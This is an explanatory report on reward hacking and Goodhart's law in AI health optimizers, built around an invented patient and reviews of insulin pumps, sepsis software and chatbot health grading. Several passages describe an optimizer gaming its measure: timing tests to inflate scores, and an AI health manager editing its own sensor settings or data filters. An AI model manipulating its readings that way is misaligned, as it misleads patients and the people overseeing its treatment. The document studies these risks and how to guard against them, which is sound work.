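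| HbA1c in type 2 diabetes | Lowering it helps prevent eye and kidney damage, but ACCORD's intensive group had more deaths | Fair, with a lower limit and a check for low glucose |
| Lipoprotein(a) | Strong genetic evidence, but a 78% reduction did not improve outcomes | Poor for now, until trials test larger reductions |
| Resting heart rate | Slowing it helped in heart failure but not in coronary disease alone | Poor for people without heart failure |
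| HDL cholesterol | Genes, niacin and CETP-blocking drugs all suggest that raising it does not help | Poor |
| Estimated VO2 max | Predicts survival, but drugs and weight loss can distort the estimate | Unproven, though useful for planning exercise |
| Heart-rate variability | Low values often accompany illness, but a dangerous rhythm can raise it | Unproven |
| Epigenetic "biological age" | Predicts disease, but clocks disagree about the same treatment | Unproven |
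| Sleep score | Manufacturers choose the formula, and users can report how rested they feel | Unproven, and rarely necessary |
| Glucose in people without diabetes | No outcome trials show that flattening normal rises helps | Unproven |

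## What changes when an AI optimizer pursues the number?

Doctors pursued biomarker targets long before software could. In ACCORD, a trial of intensive glucose lowering, doctors kept adjusting drugs to reduce HbA1c, and more of their patients died than under standard treatment. An AI health manager could make the same mistake while changing doses more often, pushing the biomarker further and searching through far more treatments. It might also find ways to improve a reading without improving health.

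Automation also has advantages. Software can check glucose every five minutes, look up every known interaction between two drugs, and apply trial results more consistently than a busy doctor can. But these abilities help Marta only to the extent that her score reflects her health.

Software that adjusts treatment quickly can overshoot its target when the reading lags behind the treatment. Suppose each increase in the dose of Marta's diabetes drug eventually lowers her HbA1c by 0.3 percentage points, but the effect builds up evenly over 12 weeks. She starts at 7.4% and the target is 6.5%, so three increases are enough. Software that raises the dose every week until the reading hits 6.5% will make eight increases in eight weeks. Most of their effect is still to come, so her HbA1c keeps falling to 5.0%. A doctor who saw her every 12 weeks would stop after three increases, at 6.5%, but would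 take 36 weeks to get there. Well-designed software would allow for the delay, but it would need a good estimate of how long Marta's delay is.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways a measure diverges from a goal under optimization: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Several often happen at once.

**Regressional.** Choosing the option with the best score favors options whose scores are too high by chance. Suppose Marta's software predicts the benefit of many treatment plans, and the true benefits and prediction errors each have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 4 points. If the software compares 10 plans, the one with the highest prediction has, on average, a predicted benefit of about 8.7 points and a true benefit of about 4.4. With 1,000 plans, those averages rise to about 18.3 and 9.2. The prediction overstates the benefit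 by more after the wider search, but Marta still gets a better plan.

Manheim and Garrabrant consider this form unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest form to beat, because someone who knows the typical size of the errors can correct for them. In this example, they would halve every prediction.

The correction fails if a few errors are enormous. Suppose that one plan in 500 would lower Marta's health by 10 points, but a flaw in the software's model makes it predict a gain of 50. A search over 10 plans has a 2% chance of including such a plan, and a search over 1,000 has an 86% chance. The software will choose the plan whenever it comes up, so the average true benefit falls from about 4 points with the narrow search to about −7 with the wide one. This is the strong form of Goodhart's law that El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe. In Marta's case, the enormous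 errors would come from treatments such as torcetrapib.

An **extremal** failure can occur when an optimizer pushes a measure so hard that it leaves the range where anyone has observed how it relates to health. Suppose improving a biomarker by *m* units gives a true benefit of *m* − 0.1*m*², while the score rises by *m*.

| Improvement in the biomarker, and in the score | True benefit |
|---|---|
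| 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |
| 12 | −2.4 |
| 15 | −7.5 |

The benefit peaks at 5 units and turns into harm beyond 10. Suppose doctors have only ever moved this biomarker by 0 to 2 units. In their records, the correlation between improvement and benefit is 0.998. A straight line fitted to those records predicts a benefit of about 9.7 at 12 units, where the patient is worse off than with no treatment. A doctor who stopped at 2 units because of side effects or lack of time would have done some good without knowing about the curve, but software that could reach 12 would need to account for it.

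Manheim and Garrabrant call this case model insufficiency, because the relationship never changed and the straight line was too simple to describe it. They also describe a change in regime, in which the relationship is different at the extreme. For example, a falling resting heart rate is usually a good sign in someone who is getting fitter, but a rate of 35 beats per minute in someone who never exercises may mean electrical signals are failing to get through the heart. *Embedded Agency* notes that such sharp changes are harder to anticipate than ordinary error.

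Sometimes nobody knows at what level raising or lowering a biomarker further stops being healthy. Bryan Johnson, an entrepreneur who publishes his biomarkers and the regimen he follows to avoid dying, lists his uric acid level among his top 1% results. Katz objects in *Bryan Johnson is the living embodiment of Goodhart's law* that most biological measures are best at a middle value, and that a very low uric acid level may not be good for anyone.

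In the **causal** case, someone changes a measure without changing the thing that made it informative. Katz gives the example of grip strength, another biomarker on Johnson's list. Researchers use it in studies of exercise and survival because they can measure it easily by having people squeeze a handle. People with a strong grip tend to be strong all over, and Katz thinks this general robustness is the likelier reason they live longer. If so, training with a hand gripper would raise the reading but barely change the risk of death. Katz has no trial to support this argument, and he concedes that a strong grip might occasionally prevent a fatal fall.

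Lifting weights improves both grip and general strength, so grip strength is still a reasonable thing to track. But if a hand gripper adds as many points as lifting and takes only five minutes a day, an optimizer will choose the gripper, even though it does less for general strength.

Marta's score has similar shortcuts. Her wristband might read 72 beats a minute on a weekday afternoon and 64 just before she wakes, so moving the official measurement to the early morning would add about 5 points to her score. Giving blood could lower her HbA1c, because her bone marrow would replace the lost red cells with new ones that have had less time to pick up glucose. Software that can choose when Marta takes her tests, and that searches for whatever raises the score, could find these shortcuts without being programmed to cheat. The defence is to fix the time and method of each test and keep them out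 of the software's control.

Manheim and Garrabrant call these examples metric manipulation. A measure can also become unreliable when an intervention changes an intermediate step between the goal and the measure. For example, an infection causes a fever by raising the body's temperature setting, and paracetamol lowers that setting without treating the infection. The patient's temperature is then no longer a useful guide to recovery.

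**Adversarial** failures can occur when people have their own reasons to move the measure. A supplement maker that knew how Marta's software picks products could choose ingredients for their effect on LDL readings and heart rate, regardless of their other effects. If an insurer offered Marta a discount for a score above 70, she could have a calmer relative wear her wristband.

The optimizer itself may also manipulate the measure it is supposed to improve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) calls this adversarial Goodhart and warns that stronger language models might do it, though the ones in its experiments were too weak. A health manager that can edit its own sensor settings or data filters would have the means to manipulate its biomarker readings.

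### A definition of reward hacking

Reward hacking is scoring well on the proxy while doing worse on the real goal, but "worse" needs a comparison. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, compare with a base policy, meaning the ordinary behaviour that people had in mind when they chose the proxy. In medicine this would be usual care. Their definition has two parts:

- The proxy must be a reasonable one. Across the situations and actions that occur under the base policy, it has a positive correlation *r* with the true reward.
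- Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for that proxy earns less true reward than the base policy does.

One example is a simulated motorway where software controls a few of the cars. With human drivers, higher average speed goes with shorter journey times, so it is a reasonable proxy. Software that maximized average speed stopped a car on the slip road. This kept other cars from merging, so the motorway traffic sped up, but the drivers stuck behind the stopped car never arrived.

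The first part of the definition excludes obviously bad proxies. Software told to maximize Marta's LDL would produce a terrible result, but nobody would call that hacking. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that an earlier definition was too strict because it counted a proxy as safe only if it was a rescaled copy of the true reward. No biomarker meets that standard, because none tracks a long and healthy life exactly.

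The second part sets a fairly low bar. If Marta's software raised her score by 30 points but left her health as it would have been under usual care, she would have spent money and effort for no health benefit, but this would not count as reward hacking.

### The insulin simulation

Laidlaw and colleagues tested these ideas partly on simulated patients with type 1 diabetes, who need insulin from outside the body. The software reads a patient's glucose and sets the insulin dose. Pan and colleagues had used the same simulator in 2022 to study reward hacking. The true reward is a standard measure of the patient's health risk, and the proxy prioritizes the cost of the insulin. The base policy is a neural network trained to imitate a conventional insulin controller.

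The researchers trained software on the proxy without restriction, and then with various penalties for departing from the base policy. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, in thousands. All the rewards are negative, and closer to zero is better.

| How the software chose insulin doses | True reward |
|---|---|
| Base policy | −72.6 |
| Optimized the proxy freely | −599.0 |
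| Optimized the proxy, with the best penalty for unusual doses | −73.4 |
| Optimized the proxy, with the best penalty for unusual situations and doses | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −43.4 |

Optimizing the flawed proxy without a penalty left the simulated patients about eight times worse off than the base policy did. With the best penalty, optimizing the same proxy closed 86% of the gap between the base policy and a policy trained on the true reward.

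Only one of the two kinds of penalty worked. Penalizing unusual doses did not help, because a policy can give slightly less insulin than usual at every step and still let glucose drift far outside the healthy range, to levels ordinary patients don't reach. The successful penalty also counted how often the patient was in each situation. For Marta, checking each recommendation against normal practice would not be enough. Somebody would also have to check whether her body was still in a state that usual care produces.

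This experiment is limited as medical evidence for two reasons. First, nobody would choose the cost of insulin as a measure of health, and automated insulin pumps for real patients target glucose itself. Second, the "true" reward was a risk score calculated from blood glucose, so it was also a surrogate, and Marta's manager would treat something like it as the proxy. The simulation shows how far an optimizer can go wrong when its target is incomplete, and that a penalty can prevent this, but it provides no evidence about whether tighter glucose control helps people live longer.

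### What the bound guarantees

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the true gain from optimizing a proxy:

*G* ≥ (1/*r*) × [*P* − √((1 − *r*²) × χ²)]

*G* is the gain in true reward over the base policy, and *P* is the gain in the score. They are measured in standard deviations of the true reward and the score, respectively, under the base policy. The correlation *r* is the one in the definition of reward hacking.

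The remaining term, χ² (chi-squared), measures how much the patient's situations and the actions taken under the new policy differ from those under the base policy. It is calculated by squaring the change in each situation's share of the time, dividing by its original share, and adding the results. If a patient has low glucose 10% of the time under usual care and the software doubles this to 20%, χ² is 0.1²/0.9 + 0.1²/0.1, or about 0.11. If low glucose instead rose from 1% to 11% of the time, also a change of 10 percentage points, χ² would be about 1.01. The same change therefore raises χ² much more when the situation was originally rare. If usual care never produces the situation, the bound does not apply.

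The term under the square root is the penalty for moving away from usual care. It shrinks to zero as the correlation approaches 1, because a perfect proxy is safe to optimize within the range of what usual care does.

Suppose the software improves the score by 0.45 standard deviations and χ² is 0.25. With a correlation of 0.8, the bound subtracts 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 from that improvement, so the true gain is at least (0.45 − 0.30)/0.8, or about 0.19 standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.3, it subtracts about 0.48 and guarantees only that any true loss is at most about 0.09 standard deviations. The bound guarantees a true gain only when the correlation is above about 0.44.

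Although the bound divides by *r*, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a weaker correlation doesn't increase the guarantee, because the score gain can never exceed √χ². The bound can guarantee a gain of at most half of √χ² when the correlation is 0.8, and at most a twentieth when it is 0.1.

They also construct cases in which a policy would improve both the score and the true reward, but the bound never rises above zero. A designer who required a positive guarantee would reject that policy and lose its benefit.

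### When nobody knows the correlation with mortality

Using the bound for Marta would require knowing the correlation between her score and her true reward, which includes how long she lives. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, point out that no principled way to choose this correlation currently exists. They also note that Laidlaw and colleagues picked the best penalty by checking which one earned the most true reward, which is impossible when the true reward is unknown.

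The strength of the penalty mattered a great deal in the insulin simulation. Laidlaw and colleagues tried seven strengths of the successful type of penalty, and only three beat the base policy's true reward of −72.6. The weakest penalty gave −164.0 and the strongest gave −113.3. The result for the strongest penalty is odd, since a very strong penalty should reproduce the base policy, and it probably reflects some difficulty in training. But by the paper's formula, the strongest penalty is the right one for a proxy with almost no correlation to the goal, so a designer who cautiously assumed a very low correlation would have left the simulated patients worse off than under usual care.

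Medical records could supply an estimate of how well a biomarker predicts death, but the bound also assumes that the description of each situation includes everything that affects the true reward. In the invented kidney clinic, for example, a drug that raises frail patients' haemoglobin creates a combination, frailty with high haemoglobin, that never occurred under usual care. The bound would correctly offer no guarantee if the records included frailty. But if the software records only haemoglobin, every reading looks common, χ² comes out small, and the drug wrongly appears safe.

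Liu and colleagues propose a more cautious method. They consider every possible true reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy, and train the software to do as well as possible under the worst of them. In their tests, which include the insulin simulation, this gave better worst-case results than the earlier penalty while staying competitive on the true reward. The method still requires someone to choose the correlation, and Liu and colleagues chose 0.9 for glucose after a search. They acknowledge that guarding against too many possible rewards can make the method overly cautious.

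They also found a weakness in the earlier method, which uses a second neural network to estimate how far the software departs from the base policy. When that network had too little training, the software still entered situations that the base policy never produced. More training reduced the problem. They detected no such situations in the glucose tests, but the network may, they say, have missed rare ones, and a patient's most dangerous states are usually rare.

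A different approach is to correct the proxy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes a method that starts by letting software optimize a flawed proxy. A person then compares records of the resulting behaviour with records from a safe reference policy and chooses the better one. The method uses these choices to learn a correction that mostly lowers the reward for behaviour the proxy overrated, and the cycle repeats. On a set of reward hacking tests, it needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch.

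This could work well for harms a person can see. A doctor shown two months of Marta's data would prefer the month without dangerous lows at night, and the repaired score would start to penalize those lows. The method is much less promising for mortality. In CAST, the trial of heart rhythm drugs, a doctor comparing the records of two surviving patients would probably have preferred the steadier heart trace, which belonged to the patient on the more dangerous drug. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also used a statistical model rather than human judges to make the choices in their experiments.

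The bound is therefore useful to a designer mainly for explaining why software should stay close to usual care, and why it should depart less when the proxy is weak. It can't guarantee that Marta will live longer, because nobody knows the correlation it depends on and it doesn't cover the most interesting treatments.

### Staying near usual care

Limiting how far the software may depart from usual care is still the most direct protection against extremal effects, and it also rules out strange combinations of treatments. But it reduces the benefit that made the software attractive. In the example where the benefit is *m* − 0.1*m*² and doctors never move the biomarker by more than 2 units, software that stays in their range gets a benefit of 1.6. The maximum is 2.5, so the patient loses more than a third of the possible benefit.

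Usual care can also be wrong. In the late 1980s, doctors commonly gave encainide or flecainide to heart attack survivors with extra heartbeats, and software that stayed close to usual care would have recommended the same drugs. It would have done no worse than the doctors, so it would not have met the definition of reward hacking.

Designers can reduce both drawbacks by choosing the base policy carefully. Marta's present habits would be a poor choice, since her LDL is 172 mg/dL. Care that follows current guidelines is better, and it allows for a statin. Differences between doctors also help, because when usual care varies more, the software can consider more options without departing from it.

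### Target ranges in place of maxima

Marta's score stops rising once a reading is low enough, but an overshoot costs nothing. A target range would penalize it.

Separate ranges would also prevent a gain in one component from offsetting damage to another. Her score adds its components together, so a drug that lowered her LDL by 60 mg/dL and raised her HbA1c by 1 percentage point would earn 20 points, lose 10 and raise her total. If each reading had to stay within its own range, the software would have to reject the drug or treat the rise in glucose.

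Keeping a biomarker within a target range doesn't prevent harm from a treatment's other effects on the body. In the septic shock trial, doctors used 546C88 to keep blood pressure within a sensible range, and more patients died than on placebo.

Patients also miss out on benefits when the target range is set in the wrong place. Before the SPRINT trial reported its results in 2015, a designer might reasonably have programmed software to keep systolic blood pressure between 120 and 140. SPRINT then found fewer deaths with a target below 120 than with a target below 140. Software using the older range would not have tried to lower patients' blood pressure below 120.

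The software must also keep the biomarker within the range. Ordinary control code can do this, but it is less clear whether a language model can. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, on simple text simulations of homeostasis, the process by which a body keeps its internal conditions steady. The model had to keep a quantity within 10 units of a target. At each step, a random disturbance moved the quantity and the model decided how much to add. It could not subtract, so when the level was too high, the right move was to add nothing. Each model did ten 100-step runs of each test.

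Both models mostly succeeded when they had one quantity to manage. With two independent quantities, they often managed both for a while and then drove one far beyond its range. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both near the target of 100 for about 40 steps, then began adding to the second quantity when it was already high enough, leaving it 227 units above the target at the end. In another run, the model added more and more, up to 325 units in a single step, and finished almost 11,000 units above the target.

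The models lost points for every step outside the range, and the feedback showed them each loss separately, so this was not reward hacking. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may have copied the pattern of their own recent actions or fallen back on a habit of maximizing, among other possible causes. They give examples of the failures but don't report how often each occurred, and both models are far less capable than those of late 2026, so the results are weak evidence of what a current model would do. They do show that a short test can miss the problem, since the failures typically came after a long period of good behaviour. A cautious designer would let the language model propose a change and have separate, simpler code check it against the range.

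### Hard limits

A hard limit forbids an action or a state no matter how much reward it would earn. For example, a limit might forbid the software to exceed a drug's approved dose or to let glucose fall below 70 mg/dL. Laidlaw and colleagues object that constraints move the difficulty from writing a good reward to writing good constraints. Someone has to anticipate each danger, and before the torcetrapib trial few people would have thought to limit aldosterone.

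Optimizers also tend to push a value right up to its limit when doing so improves the score. Suppose lower glucose earns more points, the limit is 70, and the sensor's errors have a standard deviation of 10. If the software holds the reading at exactly 70, true glucose will be below 70 about half the time. Setting the limit at 90 cuts this to about 2%, but it keeps glucose higher than it needs to be whenever the sensor is right.

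Limits on the choice of treatment are probably more valuable than limits on readings. One such rule would allow only drugs, doses and targets that have improved clinical outcomes in a trial of similar patients. At the time, it would have excluded all six of the historical failures, including ACCORD's HbA1c target of below 6%. The rule does not require anyone to guess how a treatment might do harm. But it is easy to write with hindsight, and it has serious drawbacks. People with rare diseases often have no treatment that would pass, and nobody would benefit from a good new drug until its outcome trial had finished. The rule would also have denied Marta the lower blood pressure target until 2024, when a trial first showed a clear benefit in people with diabetes. And it would exclude almost every untested combination, which removes much of the reason for having an optimizer.

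### Few changes at a time

If software changes Marta's diet, statin dose and sleep schedule in the same week and she starts to feel dizzy, nobody can tell which change to reverse. Side effects are easier to trace if the software makes one change at a time and waits for the reading to settle. Waiting also keeps it from overshooting the target by raising a dose every week when the reading takes 12 weeks to respond.

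Trying ten treatments one at a time, for 12 weeks each, takes more than two years, and delaying some of them does more harm than delaying others. If a statin had to wait behind less important experiments, each year of delay would cause up to one avoidable heart attack or stroke for every 300 people like Marta. A sensible manager would therefore start well-proven treatments promptly and use the slow schedule only for uncertain ones.

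Making changes more slowly reveals only the harms that appear during the wait. In CAST, trying one drug at a time gave no warning of the deaths.

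## What do today's automated health systems aim at, and how have they done?

Most of today's systems aim at biomarkers, and the best have improved those biomarkers in randomised trials. Insulin pumps that adjust the dose automatically have the strongest record. But the trials of all these systems, including the pumps, have been too small or too short to show whether they prevent heart attacks or deaths.

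| System | What it aims at | Who acts | Best evidence | Clinical outcomes measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated insulin pumps | Glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL | The pump, without approval | Randomised trials | Severe low glucose, ketoacidosis |
| Twin Health | HbA1c below 6.5% with few diabetes drugs | Patients follow advice, clinicians change drugs | One-year randomised trial | Quality of life |
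| AI Clinician (sepsis) | Survival to 90 days | Doctors, if they accept its advice | Old hospital records | Deaths, without randomisation |
| ChatGPT Health and Claude | No fixed target | The user | Tests of their answers | None |
| Medicare's ACCESS payments | Four biomarkers, or pain and mood | Care companies and their doctors | First results due in 2027 | Pain, function and mood |

### Insulin pumps that adjust their own dose

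People with type 1 diabetes make almost no insulin, the hormone that moves glucose out of the blood, so they have to take it. Too much insulin can kill them by making their glucose dangerously low, and a severe shortage can kill them through ketoacidosis, a buildup of acids in the blood.

An automated system connects a glucose sensor to an insulin pump through a control program. One widely used program, Control-IQ, predicts every five minutes what the person's glucose will be in half an hour. It does not change the background dose if the prediction is between 112.5 and 160 mg/dL. It gives more insulin above that range and less below it, and stops insulin if it predicts a reading under 70. If it predicts more than 180, it can add an extra dose, but at most once an hour and only 60% of the calculated amount. The user still has to tell the system about meals, because food raises glucose faster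 than injected insulin can lower it.

Doctors judge these systems mainly by time in range, the share of the day that glucose spends between 70 and 180 mg/dL. The usual goal for adults is to spend more than 70% of the day in that range and less than 4% below it. Unlike Marta's health score, time in range penalises low glucose.

In the main trial of Control-IQ, published in 2019, researchers randomly assigned 168 people aged 14 and over to the automated system or to an ordinary pump with a sensor. Over six months, time in range rose from 61% to 71% in the automated group and stayed at 59% in the comparison group. After adjustment, the difference was 11 percentage points, or about 2.6 hours a day. Time below 70 mg/dL also fell by about 13 minutes a day, and HbA1c fell by 0.33 percentage points more than in the comparison group. Nobody in either group had a severe episode of low glucose. One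 person on the automated system had ketoacidosis.

Six months is too short to see an effect on eyes, kidneys or hearts, but an older trial provides good evidence that lower glucose protects them. The Diabetes Control and Complications Trial followed 1,441 people with type 1 diabetes for an average of 6.5 years. Intensive treatment kept HbA1c at about 7%, compared with about 9% on the usual treatment of the 1980s, and cut new cases of diabetic eye disease by 76%. Later follow-up also found fewer heart attacks and strokes. The main harm was that severe low glucose became about three times as common. Automated pumps improve glucose without this increase, which is a strong reason to expect better health, although no trial has followed their users for long enough to confirm it.

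Data from ordinary use have raised one concern, a higher rate of ketoacidosis. Beate Karges and colleagues (2025) compared 3,708 young people on automated systems with 10,214 who used a pump and sensor without automation, mostly in Germany. The automated group kept their glucose in the target range for more of the time and had about a third fewer comas from low glucose. But they had 1.74 cases of ketoacidosis per 100 people each year, compared with 0.96 in the other group. That is roughly one extra case a year for every 130 users, and one fewer coma for every 340. The groups were not randomised, so people already prone to ketoacidosis may have been more likely to get the automated system. The difference may also arise because users who trust the automation are slower to notice a blocked tube.

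This harm would barely change time in range. A full day out of range with ketoacidosis would lower a person's average for the year by at most 0.3 percentage points, so anyone who runs such a system has to count these emergencies separately.

The loop also depends on accurate sensor readings. In November 2025, the manufacturer Abbott warned that some of its glucose sensors were giving falsely low readings, and said it had received reports of 736 serious injuries and seven deaths that might be connected. An automated pump acting on such a reading would withhold insulin the person needed.

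Even so, insulin dosing is close to the best case for software that steers a biomarker, with advantages that software lowering Marta's LDL would lack. A dose shows its effect within hours, so the program can correct most errors the same day. Insulin keeps working for several hours, but engineers know roughly how long, so the program can subtract what is still active before giving more. The main danger of an overdose is low glucose, which the sensor already measures. And because insulin replaces something the body lacks, a surprise like torcetrapib's effect on blood pressure is less likely than with a new drug.

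### Twin Health's diabetes programme

Type 2 diabetes is slower and involves more choices. Twin Health, a US company, gives people with the disease a glucose sensor, an activity tracker, a scale and a blood pressure cuff. Its software builds a model, which the company calls a digital twin, of how each person's glucose responds to food, sleep and exercise. An app suggests what to eat and do. Human coaches help people follow the advice, and clinicians decide whether to reduce patients' medication.

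Kevin Pantalone and colleagues tested the programme at the Cleveland Clinic in a trial published in 2025. They randomly assigned 150 people to the programme or to usual care. The participants' average HbA1c was 7.2%, close to Marta's. After a year, 71% of the programme group had an HbA1c below 6.5% while taking no diabetes drug except metformin, the standard first treatment, compared with about 2% of the usual care group. People on the programme also lost more weight (8.6% of their body weight against 4.6%) and reported better quality of life, which is a clinical outcome.

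Chance does not explain an effect this large, but the programme group also got coaching, devices and far more attention, and everyone knew which group they were in. The trial therefore supports the whole package and can't show how much the digital twin contributed. A comparison group with the same coaches and devices but generic advice would have isolated the twin's effect.

The choice of target is a more serious concern, because patients counted as successes only if they stopped nearly all diabetes drugs. The share of the programme group taking GLP-1 drugs (the class that includes Ozempic) fell from 41% to 6%. For SGLT2 inhibitors, which make the kidneys pass glucose into the urine, it fell from 27% to 1%. Stopping a drug saves money and spares people its side effects, but both classes have done more than lower glucose. In a trial of people with diabetes and cardiovascular disease, the SGLT2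 inhibitor empagliflozin reduced cardiovascular deaths by 38%, far more than its modest effect on HbA1c would predict.

Suppose two people have heart disease. One has an HbA1c of 6.4% without drugs, and the other has 6.2% on empagliflozin. The trial's definition counts the first as a success and the second as a failure, although the second may well be less likely to die. This is the reverse of the torcetrapib problem, because the drug may protect people in ways the biomarker doesn't measure. We don't know whether anyone in the trial lost such protection, and 150 people would have too few heart attacks in one year to tell.

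An older trial, Look AHEAD, gives some idea of what to expect in the long run. It gave 5,145 people with type 2 diabetes either intensive coaching on diet and exercise or basic education. The coached group also lost 8.6% of their weight in the first year, and their HbA1c improved. Yet after almost ten years they had had about as many heart attacks, strokes and related events as the group given basic education (hazard ratio 0.95, confidence interval 0.83 to 1.09). The coaching was still worthwhile for many people because it had other benefits, including better mobility. Twin Health's patients may do better if they keep more of the weight off, but first-year results can't show whether they will.

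### Learning to treat sepsis from hospital records

Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, kills quickly enough that software can be trained on whether patients survive. The best-known attempt is the AI Clinician, which Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues at Imperial College London published in 2018. They trained it by reinforcement learning on the records of 17,083 intensive care admissions and tested it on 79,073 more from other hospitals. Every four hours, the software assigned the patient to one of 750 states and chose one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The reward was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not.

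The AI Clinician aimed at a clinical outcome, so a misleading biomarker was not its main problem. In the test records, death rates were lowest among patients whose doctors gave doses close to those the software would have chosen. On average, the software recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave.

The software never treated anyone, so its apparent advantage over doctors may be misleading. Doctors often give an unusually large dose because they have noticed something alarming, perhaps mottled skin or confusion, that isn't in the records. Such patients would die more often whatever the dose, so the software's moderate recommendation would look better than the doctor's choice.

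Matching records are also scarce. Over three days the software makes 18 decisions. If doctors' choices matched the software's 70% of the time at each step, independently, all 18 would match for only 0.16% of patients, or about 28 of the 17,083. Statisticians can extract some information from partial matches, but the estimate of how many lives the software would save still depends heavily on a few patients. Omer Gottesman and colleagues warned about both problems in guidelines for the field. Russell Jeter and colleagues (2019) examined the AI Clinician's recommendations for individual patients and disputed that it had learned an optimal strategy.

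More recent work is narrower. In 2025, Alexandre Kalimouttou and colleagues used reinforcement learning only to decide when patients in septic shock who were already on one vasopressor, norepinephrine, should start a second, vasopressin. Under their rule, 87% of patients would have received vasopressin, compared with the 31% who actually did, and they would have started it while on a lower dose of norepinephrine. When doctors' decisions matched the rule, the odds of dying in hospital were 0.81 times as high as when they didn't (confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91), and the pattern held in data from hospitals not used to train the software.

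A single yes-or-no decision is much easier to match with past records than 18 choices among 25 doses, so this is better evidence. But it has the same weakness, because doctors who start vasopressin early may differ from other doctors in many ways. In an earlier randomised trial of 778 patients, 35% of those given vasopressin had died after 28 days, against 39% of those given norepinephrine alone, a difference that could be due to chance. That trial didn't test the new rule's timing. The rule is a good candidate for its own trial, which could finish within months of enrolling its last patient because the outcome comes so soon.

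### Assistants that read a person's watch data

Consumer assistants have less control than any of these systems, since they explain and advise while the user decides. They also have no fixed target, so when a user asks how to improve, the assistant has to choose which numbers matter. It often chooses the ones the user's watch reports.

Xu and Heydari describe an example from Google's Personal Health Agent, a research prototype whose makers say it is not tied to any product. It combines three language model agents that analyse data, supply medical knowledge and coach the user. When asked about someone's biggest sleep problem, it cited deep sleep of 12.7%, below a recommended 20 to 25%, and a "readiness score" of 48.9, below an ideal of 70 to 100. Before giving advice, it also asked about a clinical outcome, whether the person felt rested on waking.

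Google's team ran ten evaluations, with more than 7,000 human ratings and about 1,100 hours of work by experts and users. Data scientists judged the prototype's analysis plans, doctors judged how it interpreted data from 30 invented patients, and health coaches judged its conversations. The team reports that the specialised agents did better than the ordinary language models it compared them with. The evaluations tested the quality of the answers unusually thoroughly, but none followed people to see whether they slept better or became healthier.

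In an informal test in January 2026, technology columnist Geoffrey Fowler gave ChatGPT Health ten years of Apple Watch data, including 29 million steps and 6 million heartbeat measurements, and asked it to grade his heart. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data*, it gave him an F, a failing grade. When he added his medical records, the grade rose to a D. His doctor disagreed and said his risk of a heart attack was so low that insurance probably wouldn't pay for a further fitness test.

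ChatGPT had Fowler's weight, blood pressure and cholesterol, but it relied heavily on his watch's estimate of VO2 max, a measure of fitness. Independent researchers have found that these estimates are an average of 13% too low, so a person with a true value of 40 might see about 35. ChatGPT also stressed heart-rate variability, which the cardiologist Eric Topol told Fowler should not be the main basis for such a grade. Topol called the whole assessment "baseless". By the earlier grading of biomarkers, ChatGPT gave more weight to two unproven targets than to two good ones, blood pressure and LDL.

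Fowler's recorded resting heart rate also jumped whenever he bought a new watch, which suggests that the devices measured it differently. ChatGPT treated the jumps as changes in his health. A health manager that made the same mistake might prescribe treatment when the user had only changed watches.

When Fowler repeated his question, the grade varied between F and B. ChatGPT forgot his age and sex across conversations, and sometimes ignored recent blood tests it had access to. This instability is worse for an optimizer than a grade that is consistently too harsh. Suppose an assistant gave Marta a D on Monday, recommended a supplement, and gave her a B on Friday. She would probably credit the supplement, although the grade could have changed as much without it.

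OpenAI told Fowler that it couldn't reproduce ChatGPT's wild swings. It said ChatGPT might weigh data sources slightly differently from one conversation to the next, and that it was working on more stable answers before opening the product beyond a waiting list. Given the same data, Anthropic's Claude graded his heart C, and between C and B− on repeated tries. Anthropic attributed the variation to the nature of chatbots. Fowler thought Claude, too, wasn't critical enough of the VO2 max estimate. His doctor suggested testing his lipoprotein(a), but neither assistant did. Both companies say their products don't diagnose and can't replace a doctor. Fowler did find ChatGPT useful for plotting his data and for narrow questions, such as how his activity had changed after he had children.

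This was one man's experience with early versions, and companies replace the models behind such products every few months, so the grades are poor evidence of how either assistant performs at the end of 2026. But Fowler's test is easy to repeat, and a company could publish how much its grades vary when nothing about the user has changed.

Standard benchmarks, or sets of test questions, would not reveal most of these faults. Mirhosseini and Sefidgar (2026), in *How Well Do Benchmarks Evaluate LLMs' Use for Personal Health Informatics?*, reviewed eight benchmarks for assistants that work with personal health data. Of the 27,801 questions they sorted by type, 99.5% asked for data analysis, such as a user's total running distance last month. The remaining 0.5% asked for advice based on the data, checks of its quality or help with setting up tracking. An assistant could score very well without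 noticing that a new watch had changed the readings. The benchmarks whose scoring they could examine also allowed only one reply per question, so an assistant earned no credit for asking what the user meant.

Some newer tests cover longer use. In *A Self-Evolving Agent for Longitudinal Personal Health Management*, Li, Deng and colleagues (2026) built HealthJev, an assistant that decides after each conversation what to remember. They tested it over 90 simulated days on 20 simulated users based on real patients' records. Another AI model scored each day's conversation from 0 to 1 for things such as remembering facts, using up-to-date values and responding to dangerous readings. HealthJev averaged 0.668, compared with 0.634 for the best of four alternatives and 0.510 for a version with no memory.

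Better memory would have helped when the assistant forgot Fowler's age and sex. But the advice can't change a simulated user's health, so the score measures the quality of the conversation. An assistant that learns from experience can also learn false lessons. Li and colleagues trained a filter to keep these out of the memory, and it matched the reference answers 73.5% of the time on a test where guessing would give 50%.

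### Medicare's payments for results

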